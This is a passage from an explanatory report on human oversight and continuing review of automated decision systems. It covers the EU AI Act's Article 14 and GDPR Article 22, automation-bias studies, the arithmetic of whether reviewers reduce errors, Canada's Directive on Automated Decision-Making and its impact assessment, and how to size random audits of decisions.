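- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Another article requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this double check as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

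Some of these requirements are hard to meet. A provider cannot ensure that a tired official stays aware of automation bias, even with a warning on the screen. Unlike a hiring tool, Amazon's database could not halt in a safe state. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so it is unclear how a provider would prove that oversight is effective.

### Approval, supervision and authority over use

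People use the phrase "human in the loop" for arrangements that give a person very different powers.

| Arrangement | What the person decides | Example | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision | Whether this result stands | A compliance officer who checks a welfare debt before the agency claims it | Too many cases and too little time |
| Supervision with power to intervene | Whether a running system should continue | Knight Capital's staff on the morning of the failure | The person understands the problem too late |
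| Authority over use | Whether the organisation should use the system at all | The Michigan committee that paused the sepsis alerts | Nobody raises the question again after the launch |

Article 14 lets overseers approve results, through the power to override them, and supervise the system, through a stop button. It does not give them authority over whether the system is used, because they can decide not to use it only in a "particular situation". A recruiter who concludes that a ranking tool is useless can ignore it for every applicant she sees, but she cannot make her employer stop using it.

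### The postponed dates

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply from August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 to the products in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its main stated reasons were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their supervisory bodies.

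Most of those standards are still unpublished. The European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies that want to prepare can use guidance such as a guideline on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, a note by the law firm William Fry dated 3 December 2026, gives the same dates and mentions no further delay.

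Systems already in use before those dates come under the rule only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 and never alters it could stay outside Article 14 indefinitely, even if the applicants and the jobs change completely. This gives companies a reason to leave old systems alone, a habit that makes drift dangerous. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

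### Automated decisions under data protection law

An older EU rule applies to many of the same decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

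The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole. A lender could have an employee confirm each result with a click and say that a person had decided. Two companies can also split the work so that neither seems to make an automated decision. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, addressed this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved.

SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected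 her complaint, and she went to court.

The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender counted as making the decision, nobody would have to honour OQ's right to an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know that logic.

The EU court closed this gap by holding, according to the National Law Review, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to set up, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal analysis site, notes that the EU court relied on the German court's account of lenders' behaviour, in which a poor score nearly always led to a refusal.

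The court looked at how much the human at the end of the process really contributes, which makes it harder to evade Article 22 with a token reviewer. It did not say how much influence counts as "strong". A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with poor scores clearly draws strongly on the scores, but one that refuses 60 could argue that its staff make up their own minds.

According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance on the AI Act similarly focuses on a system's actual influence on employment decisions, so a hiring tool may be high-risk even if a manager formally makes the final decision.

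The Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of EU digital law. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a compromise text among the member states that appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks will begin once the Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

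### Bainbridge's irony and the trouble with reliable machines

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic argument against relying on human monitors. Its main irony is that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on the human operator. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something unusual happens.

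Bainbridge doubted that anyone could monitor a computer's decisions well, writing that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". A computer can decide faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the operator cannot check each step as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is odd to rely on that same judgement to decide when the computer is wrong.

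She added that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, and that skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be out of practice when the machine hands over control.

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues applied this work to machine learning, concentrating on the attitude of the person watching the system. When a system is usually right, people come to assume that it always is and stop checking. Both experts and beginners do this, and training does little to prevent it. People watch an unreliable system more carefully, so the greatest danger comes from systems that are very good but still make serious mistakes.

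Suppose a program makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and an alert reviewer catches half of them, leaving 100. The company improves the program until it makes only 10 mistakes. The reviewer now sees one error in every thousand cases, stops looking closely and catches one of the ten. She catches a much smaller share of the errors, but the public is much better off because only nine get through. Zerilli and colleagues accept this, and think inattention hardly matters once a system is clearly better than a skilled person, but it matters a great deal if those nine errors are wrongful arrests that an attentive officer would have prevented.

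People who trust a bad system may also fail to scrutinize it. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, described a system in Washington, D.C., that stayed in use for 14 years because people assumed it had been rigorously validated, until someone successfully challenged it in court.

### What experiments show about reviewers

To correct an error, a reviewer has to see the relevant facts, recognise that the result is wrong, and have the time and authority to change it. Her review reduces the total number of errors only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces.

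A reviewer who sees only a program's score, or only the data the program used, has little to check the score against. The lender in OQ's case saw a score but not the reasons for it. Staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could compare a risk score with the calls they heard and the family's records. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a technical fault had made some of these scores wrong, and found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, though nobody had told them about the fault. But the political scientist Virginia Eubanks found that staff there were tempted to adjust their own estimates of risk to match the model's.

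**Recognising the error.** Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to about 46 per cent.

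Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model available. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for those whose advice was correct. The trial was small and used written cases instead of patients, but it bears on Article 14's demand that overseers stay aware of automation bias. The 2026 regulation also relaxed organisations' duty to ensure that their staff are sufficiently AI-literate. They now only have to take measures that support AI literacy.

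Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose among equally qualified candidates of different races for 16 kinds of job. Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90 per cent of the time. The participants were online volunteers, and professional recruiters might do better. But reviewing each choice separately also hides this kind of error, because any one recommendation may be reasonable and the bias appears only when someone counts how often each race is recommended.

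Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, attribute much of the difficulty of human oversight to a lack of warning signs. A radiologist who sees a patient move during a scan knows the image will be poor. Most AI systems give no comparable sign when an input is unlike anything in their training data, and they can be wrong with high confidence. Users therefore have only a general accuracy figure to guide them. Some trust the system too much, while others reject good advice.

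Evidence on how time and authority affect human reviewers comes mostly from workplaces, where it is harder to isolate causes. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Researchers found that clerks were short of time and worried about how their supervisors would react if they changed a result, though the low figure could also mean that the program was nearly always right.

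Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Adding AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The latter case applies to an agency that buys a program because it outperforms the agency's staff and then has the same staff check it.

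### A reviewer who more than triples the errors

A reviewer who seems useful can still do harm. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. The reviewer has the information she needs in 80 per cent of the wrong cases, recognises the error in half of those, and has the time and authority to correct three-quarters of the errors she recognises. She therefore corrects 30 per cent of the errors (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75), or 60 cases, and leaves 140.

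She also overturns 5 per cent of the 9,800 right decisions, which creates 490 new errors and raises the total number of errors from 200 to 630. Even if she caught all 200 original errors, there would still be 490.

Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, c the share of wrong decisions she corrects and f the share of right decisions she spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

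If a reviewer corrects 30 per cent of the system's wrong decisions and spoils 5 per cent of its right ones, she reduces the total number of errors only when the system is wrong in more than one case in seven, or about 14 per cent. In this example it is wrong in only 2 per cent. To break even on all 10,000 cases, she could spoil no more than 60 right decisions, or 0.6 per cent of them.

Selective review can work better because the reviewer concentrates on cases where errors are common. Suppose the agency picks out 500 doubtful cases, and 120 of them are wrong.

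| Method | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Review of all 10,000 cases | 60 | 490 | 630 |
| Review of the 500 doubtful cases, with the same accuracy | 36 | 19 | 183 |
| The same 500 cases, if she corrects 60% of errors and spoils 2% of right decisions | 72 | 8 | 136 |
| 500 badly chosen cases, only 25 of them wrong, with the original accuracy | 8 | 24 | 216 |

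The better accuracy in the fourth row is plausible because she has more time for each case. Three minutes on each of 10,000 cases comes to 500 hours, enough for an hour on each of the 500. But the benefit depends on choosing the right cases, and a program that is confidently wrong will not flag its own worst mistakes. In the two middle examples, nobody looks at the 80 errors outside the selection. The agency would need to check a random sample of the other 9,500 cases to estimate how many errors it was missing. It would also need to let people who believe they have been wronged ask for a review.

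A count of errors also treats them all as equally bad. If all 10,000 decisions were refusals of a benefit, reviewing every one would correct 60 wrongful refusals but also grant the benefit to 490 people who did not qualify. The review would be worthwhile to anyone who considers a wrongful refusal more than about eight times as bad as a wrongful payment, which is a reasonable view if the benefit pays for food.

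### Green's criticism of oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, criticized the legal rules themselves in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they generally relied on people to do things that the evidence suggests people cannot do. He also argued that such policies cause harm by making it easier for a government to adopt a flawed program, because a human will supposedly correct it, and by shifting the blame for its mistakes from the agency and the supplier to the clerk who approved them.

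Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could review this justification before the agency went ahead. This moves the main human judgement from approving each case to deciding whether to use the algorithm, when people have more time and can look at results across many cases.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and test for accuracy, and Article 14 describes oversight as a protection against risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements. This partly answers Green's charge, but a clerk may still be blamed for an error she had no realistic chance of catching. Green's own proposal also has a weakness, because proof obtained before a launch can go out of date. An agency would have to repeat the test while the system is in use.

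### Loss of skill

An override is useful only if the person can still do the work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies that 19 very experienced doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648).

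That is six fewer patients with a detected growth in every 100, which would be a serious loss. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, of Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that total colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 once the AI-assisted ones were included, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. Three months is also a short time for a specialist to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures.

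Another figure from the study supports the critics. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in about 25 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. Since such tools usually raise detection, a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain part of the fall. The study is a good reason to run a longer trial with a control group, but it does not establish that AI made the doctors less skilled.

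Evidence from other professions supports the same conclusion, though much of it is self-reported. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who said that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to do the work unaided. They also cite auditors who had worked mainly with support software and performed worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues who had not. In another study, students gave each other better feedback with an AI tool but did markedly worse once the researchers removed it. Those students may never have acquired the skill, rather than lost it, which is a particular risk in a profession that trains beginners on routine work it now automates.

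Buijsman and colleagues argue that the operator's own autonomy is at stake. To govern your own decisions in a field, they say, you need competence, including a sense of when you might be wrong, and values that are really yours. A doctor who can no longer tell a good recommendation from a bad one can still legally reject it, but she has little basis for deciding when to. Long use of a system may also change what she cares about without her noticing.

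They do not regard every loss of skill as a problem. A programmer who forgets how to write some code by hand may be better off if she produces better programs with an assistant. The loss matters more when she also has to check the machine or sometimes work without it. Article 14 gives overseers the job of checking the machine, and an outage like Amazon's could leave thousands of people working without it on the same night.

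### When oversight can work

Defenders of human oversight can fairly object that many of these experiments tested people under poor conditions. The reviewers often had little time, no information that the machine lacked, and no feedback on their mistakes. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) argues that the person needs "a real job", and that oversight should cost a little at first and save a great deal later.

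The best evidence for this comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to that procedure or to one that used AI. The AI system scored the scans, sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, and had 44 per cent fewer readings to do. In results published in 2026, cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76 in the other group.

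The radiologists in this trial had a defined task, professional training, the scan itself and full authority to decide whether to call a woman back. The trial compared two complete procedures, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added to the AI. But it does show that radiologists working with AI can do better than two radiologists did without it, in a field where Dratsch's experiment had found severe automation bias.

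Zerilli and colleagues also propose dividing the work between people and machines. A machine that is clearly better than people at one part of a decision should do that part alone, while people do the parts that need conversation, empathy or judgement about an unusual case. This keeps people busy and in practice, and spares them from watching a screen where nothing happens. They also suggest that decision-makers could form their own view before seeing the machine's, but note that nobody has shown this works reliably. Buijsman and colleagues recommend warnings when an input is unfamiliar, training that protects existing skills, and pauses that make people reflect before they accept a suggestion.

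There are also reasons besides accuracy to keep a person involved. Someone who loses a benefit or a job may want to explain herself to a person who can respond, and Article 22 protects that wish in many cases. Listening to her and giving reasons serves her autonomy even when the reviewer upholds the decision. This argument supports having a human hear objections more than having one silently approve thousands of files.

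An organisation can measure whether its own reviewers help by slipping cases with known errors into their normal work and having a second team re-examine a sample of the decisions they overturn. If a reviewer catches 30 of 100 planted errors, her true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 21 and 39 per cent. The organisation can use that rate and the share of correct decisions she wrongly overturns to work out whether she should check every case, only the doubtful ones or none.

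## Canada's directive and ethical review that continues after launch

An organisation that measures its reviewers' performance this year learns little about how they will perform in three years, with different cases and perhaps a new version of the program. Someone also has to ask whether the organisation should use the program at all, and ask again when circumstances change. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required Canadian federal departments to do some of this since April 2020.

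The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees how the government is run, amended the directive in June 2025 after a fourth review. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring among the changes.

### Which systems the directive covers

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers any system that makes an administrative decision, or helps an officer make one, where the decision can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes a program that only shows the officer a score or a summary of the file, so Canada avoids the loophole created by the word "solely" in European privacy law. The directive applies to any type of technology, so it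 can cover a simple set of rules as well as a neural network.

The directive has substantial exclusions. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefits, because of the law that created the agency. The armed forces and national security systems are also excluded, although the government encourages departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them.

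Systems that only automate a calculation, or apply a clear legal rule such as a minimum age of 18, are also exempt. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an official could wrongly apply this exemption. The scheme averaged a year's income, a method that the law did not prescribe and that replaced an officer's judgement, so on a fair reading the directive would have covered it. But an official who sincerely believed that averaging was only a calculation might never have started an assessment.

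### From the questionnaire to an impact level

A department must complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before launching a system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 75. The score places the system on one of four levels, which determine many of the department's duties.

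| Level | Expected impact | Share of maximum score | Outside experts before launch | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0 to 25% | None required | The system may |
| II | Moderate | 26 to 50% | At least one | The system may |
| III | High | 51 to 75% | At least one | A person |
| IV | Very high | 76 to 100% | At least two, with separate reports | A person |

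The last column follows the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the later amendments, kept the same division and added that people should be able to override the system at every level.

If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for reducing risk, it can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. Suppose a project has 96 risk points, or 57 per cent of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. With 60 of the 75 points for reducing risk, its score falls to 81.6, or 48 per cent, and it drops to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. With 59 points, it would stay at Level III.

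The weights are also debatable. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, and questions about the system's impact up to 52. A project with the worst possible answers on impact and type of decision, and no points for anything else, would score 60 out of 169 and be rated Level II. That combination is unlikely in a real project, but it shows that severe effects on people are not enough by themselves to put a system on the upper levels.

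The instructions for unknown answers are harder to defend. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about reducing risk, because the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm. But for questions about the risk itself, the rule gives a department that has not investigated a danger a lower risk score than one that has investigated and found it.

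### A program that sorts visa applications

In 2022, Canada's immigration department published an assessment of a program that sorts visitor visa applications from people outside the country. According to the assessment, the program uses personal information and applies rules derived partly by machine learning from past decisions. It can find a straightforward applicant eligible for a visa, but an officer still checks whether anything, such as a criminal record, bars the person from entering Canada. The program does not refuse anyone, and more complicated applications go to an officer for a full decision.

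The assessment rated the program Level II. Under the April 2023 text, a department with a Level II system must consult at least one outside expert and publish the review or a summary of it. It must also analyse how the system might affect different groups of people, tell applicants that it uses automation, and give anyone it refuses a meaningful explanation. The program can keep approving eligibility without an officer, though Level III would require one for a final decision.

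Level II is meant for decisions whose effects are likely to be moderate, reversible and short. That description fits a tourist who can apply again next month much better than someone who wants to attend a parent's funeral, for whom a visa that arrives a month late is useless. The program cannot refuse applicants, but its sorting still affects them because officers look more closely at the files it marks as complicated. Even if every final decision was correct, the department would need to compare delays and refusals across groups of applicants to see whether the sorting was fair.

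### Review before the launch and afterwards

The outside experts are the main check on a department's answers to the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests giving them one to three months. They first compare the answers with the evidence. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it. They also examine the data, privacy, security, fairness and plans for managing risk.

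But the department chooses the experts and may pay them, although the guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest. The department can also reject the experts' recommendations if it gives a reason. And because Level I systems need no peer review, a department that wrongly scores its system as Level I won't get the review that could have corrected the score.

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of design and again just before launch. After that, it has to review and update its answers on a schedule it chooses, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems on the top two levels, those that affect many people, and those whose surroundings change quickly.

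A system needs a new assessment after changes such as a significant upgrade to its analysis, a different population of clients, or use for another service. It does not need one after security patches, routine maintenance or a move, unchanged, to another host. Retraining a model does not require one either if it has no significant effect on how the model works, but a department can only know that by testing the retrained model.

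These triggers mostly concern changes a department makes to its system. The pandemic changed the patients whom Michigan's sepsis model was scoring, but nobody at the hospital had modified the model. In a Canadian department, a similar change might go unexamined until the next scheduled review unless routine monitoring revealed it. The 2023 text requires departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule. The 2024 draft also proposed that they record complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides of the system, then use these records to find and correct faults. Such a rule could have drawn attention to the tribunal rulings against Robodebt, which the Australian government treated as separate cases.

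The government has found it hard to keep up frequent reviews of its own directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) provided for a review every six months. Staff later proposed reviews every two years in the Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, and the 2023 text includes that change.

### Compliance and the problem of self-assessment

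There is little evidence on compliance. Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, had identified nearly 300 federal projects involving AI by April 2024, when the government had published fewer than 20 assessments. These figures do not show how many departments broke the rule, because many uses of AI, such as spam filters and research tools, fall outside the directive, and some of the systems were older than the rule. To find out, someone would have to check whether each project without an assessment needed one.

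A person harmed by a system may also find the directive hard to enforce, because it is an instruction within the government and lacks the binding legal status of a statute. The Treasury Board can impose consequences on a department that ignores it, but only if officials notice and are willing to act against their colleagues.

AIGS Canada, an AI safety advocacy group, wants much stricter rules. Its *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The group takes nuclear power and aviation as its models. Those safeguards would be excessive for a program that sorts permit applications, but a safety case has a clear advantage over the questionnaire, because a department that does not know whether its system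 is safe cannot complete a safety case by choosing the lowest score.

The government has answered some of the criticism by giving departments more guidance. When people it consulted were unsure what the directive covered, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat promised guidelines with examples. It published the guide on scope in June 2024, four years after the directive became binding. It responded to doubts about self-assessment mainly with its January 2025 peer review guide. The 2024 draft also proposed that departments send the Secretariat a summary of how a system meets the requirements before launching it, and that the Secretariat monitor how departments apply the directive. But the summary would still be a self-assessment unless someone at the Secretariat checked it against the system.

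### Advance approval of planned changes

In the United States, an outside regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), normally has to authorise a significant change to a medical device, including software, before patients are exposed to it. This is awkward for makers who want to retrain their software every few months, so in December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

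In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain once a year a program that looks for strokes on brain scans. It could commit to testing each new version on the same 1,000 scans, which it never uses for training, and to releasing the version only if it finds at least as many strokes as the old one without raising more false alarms. The maker can make changes within the plan without another application, but it cannot use the plan to give the device a new purpose.

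This can prevent a company from releasing an untested update or gradually turning one product into another. It also removes a reason to leave an outdated model in place. But the plan covers changes the maker intends to make, and a hospital's patients, equipment or staffing can change while the software stays the same. The regulator also depends on the maker to follow the plan. A test on the same scans every year becomes less informative as hospitals buy new scanners.

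### European duties after sale

The EU AI Act treats planned changes similarly. Providers must assess whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". This means either a change that was not planned in the first assessment and affects compliance, or a change to the system's intended purpose. Changes to a learning system that the provider specified in advance do not count. For most of the sensitive uses in the Act, including hiring and credit, providers do the assessment themselves, so Europe shares Canada's problem with self-assessment.

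The Act also imposes duties that apply even if a system is not modified. Providers must collect and analyse information about how each system performs throughout its lifetime. They must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. If an organisation has reason to think a system it uses presents a risk, it must suspend use of the system and tell the provider and the authorities. The authorities can order a provider to correct a system or withdraw it from the market.

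These powers are stronger than anything in Canada's directive but, like Article 14, they do not apply yet. The delay followed sustained industry pressure, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026).

Even once the duties apply, a provider will know mostly what its customers tell it. An employer may never learn that a hiring tool rejected a good applicant, and so have nothing to report. A bank whose credit model raises profits has little reason to report that the model treats one group of customers badly. Many harms build up through small decisions, none of which may look like a serious incident.

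### Stanford's review of research proposals

Stanford University started its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to consider how technology developed through research might harm people outside the study. Ordinary research ethics boards protect a study's participants and usually do not consider these wider dangers.

Researchers who apply for money from a participating programme write a statement about the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads it and may ask for changes. The researchers do not get the money until they complete the process. The panel can therefore influence a project before anyone has built anything, when changes are easiest to make.

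Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021) evaluated the panel's first year, in which it reviewed 41 proposals for AI research. Of the researchers who answered their survey, 58 per cent felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The panel most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to include a wider range of people in the research, harmful uses of the results, and unrepresentative data.

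The result is encouraging, especially as critics often expect researchers to resent this kind of review. But the sample was so small that the true share of researchers who felt influenced could plausibly be from 37 to 77 per cent. The researchers also depended on the programme for money, which may have made their answers more polite. The study measured opinions and changes to plans, and could not show whether the review prevented harm years later. The panel has much less influence once the money has been released, and another organisation may use the results for a purpose that neither the panel nor the researchers considered.

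### What organisations struggle to monitor

Reviewing a system after launch requires information about what it is doing, which organisations often lack. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the difficulties for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies.

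Participants lacked trusted standards for monitoring and were often unsure what to measure. Common tools are hard to build because what works for one use may not work for another. Some participants did not know what their organisation planned to do if monitoring found an anomaly. This is a serious gap, because staff who get an alarm but have no planned response are in the same position as Knight Capital's technology team.

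Other obstacles come from the way companies supply and use AI. A business that builds a product on another company's model often cannot see how the model works or what data went into it, while the model's developer may not know how its customers use it. Employees also use AI services through personal accounts, so an employer may monitor only the systems it knows about. Detailed records would help, but they can expose users' private information. There is no common format or central place for reporting incidents, and one participant complained that incident monitoring depended heavily on news coverage.

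Rao and colleagues also list shortages of money, computing power and qualified staff, along with competitive pressure to release products quickly. New features arrive faster than people can check them, and human review is hard to expand at the same pace. Workshop participants discussed the interaction between people and systems more than the published research did, which suggests that researchers have neglected it. The project recorded what experts considered difficult and did not test any solutions.

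### Why accuracy does not settle the ethical questions

Suppose a benefits agency uses a program to pick claims that may contain a mistake, and 90 per cent of the claims it picks do contain one. An officer telephones each claimant, so a wrong pick leads to a ten-minute call. A year later the agency starts to suspend payments automatically while it investigates. An accuracy monitor would show no change, because the program is still right 90 per cent of the time, but one in ten of the people it picks now has payments suspended by mistake and may be unable to pay the rent.

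If the agency extends the program to 16-year-olds, it has to ask whether they will understand the letter, know how to object, or have an adult who can help, even if the model's predictions are just as accurate for them. These questions concern what the agency owes the people it makes decisions about, so it can't answer them by measuring the model.

Greater accuracy can make an objectionable use worse. A landlord might buy a program that predicts which tenants will pay a large rent increase because they cannot afford to move. More accurate predictions would help him exploit those tenants more effectively. An ethical review should therefore reconsider the system's purpose, the people it affects and the consequences of an error whenever any of these changes, even if the system performs well.

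### How many decisions to check

Random checks are still one of the best ways to find faults that nobody has complained about. If a share p of decisions is seriously wrong, and an agency checks n decisions at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong decision is

1 − (1 − p)^n

(1 − p) is the chance that one decision is sound, and raising it to the power of n gives the chance that all n are sound. If 0.5 per cent of decisions are wrong and 600 are checked, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is 1 − 0.995^600, or about 95 per cent.

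The delay depends on how quickly the agency makes those checks. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions a week, of which 50 are seriously wrong.

| Pace of checking | Time to reach 600 checks | Wrong decisions made in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 600 a week | 1 week | 50 |
| 100 a week | 6 weeks | 300 |
| 50 a month | 1 year | 2,600 |

The agency may find a mistake earlier. It has an even chance of finding one within 139 checks, but at 50 checks a month that still takes nearly three months.

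The formula assumes that the checker recognises every error. If she recognises only 30 per cent, the chance of finding an error in 600 checks falls from 95 to 59 per cent, and she would need about 2,000 checks to get back to 95 per cent. Even if 600 perfect checks find nothing, the agency can conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 0.5 per cent. At 10,000 decisions a week, almost 50 people could still be wronged every week.

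Random sampling is also poor at showing whom the errors affect. Suppose one claimant in 100 has an unusual employment contract, and half the decisions about these people are wrong. This again makes 0.5 per cent of all decisions wrong, so 600 checks will probably find an error. But the sample will include only about six people from the group and about three mistakes. A manager could easily take these for scattered errors in an otherwise excellent system, and not notice that the program is wrong half the time for people with that contract.

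The agency may miss the problem if the group is five times smaller. If one claimant in 500 belongs to the group, the overall error rate is 0.1 per cent, and the chance of finding an error in 600 checks is only 45 per cent. Checking five decisions from the group would give a 97 per cent chance, but the agency has to know which group to check, and complaints are often the first clue.

### What continuing review would need

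The elements below would make up a system of continuing review. Some have more support than others, and nobody appears to have tested them all together.

| Element | What it would involve | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | One senior official who answers for the system and has to respond to warnings | Canada requires this, but its effect is unmeasured |
| Review triggers | A new review after a change of use, population or software, or when errors, complaints or overrides pass a set limit | Regulators already use triggers for changes to a system. Numerical limits on complaints and overrides are mostly a proposal |
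| Independent reviewers | People who did not build the system and whom its owner did not choose | Good evidence that outsiders find faults, from tests of the sepsis model. Stanford's survey suggests that they influence designs |
| Route for complaints | A record of every complaint, with someone responsible for looking for patterns | Evidence from single cases, such as the nurses' complaints at Michigan |
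| Power to suspend | A person or committee who can stop the system without asking its supplier or sponsor | Evidence from single cases, such as Michigan's pause |
| Tested fallback | Staff and procedures that have recently done the work without the system | Independent copies of data helped Amazon's customers. Regular rehearsals for decision systems are a proposal |
| Expiry date | An approval that ends on a fixed day unless someone renews it | A proposal for most decision systems, with no evidence yet on results |

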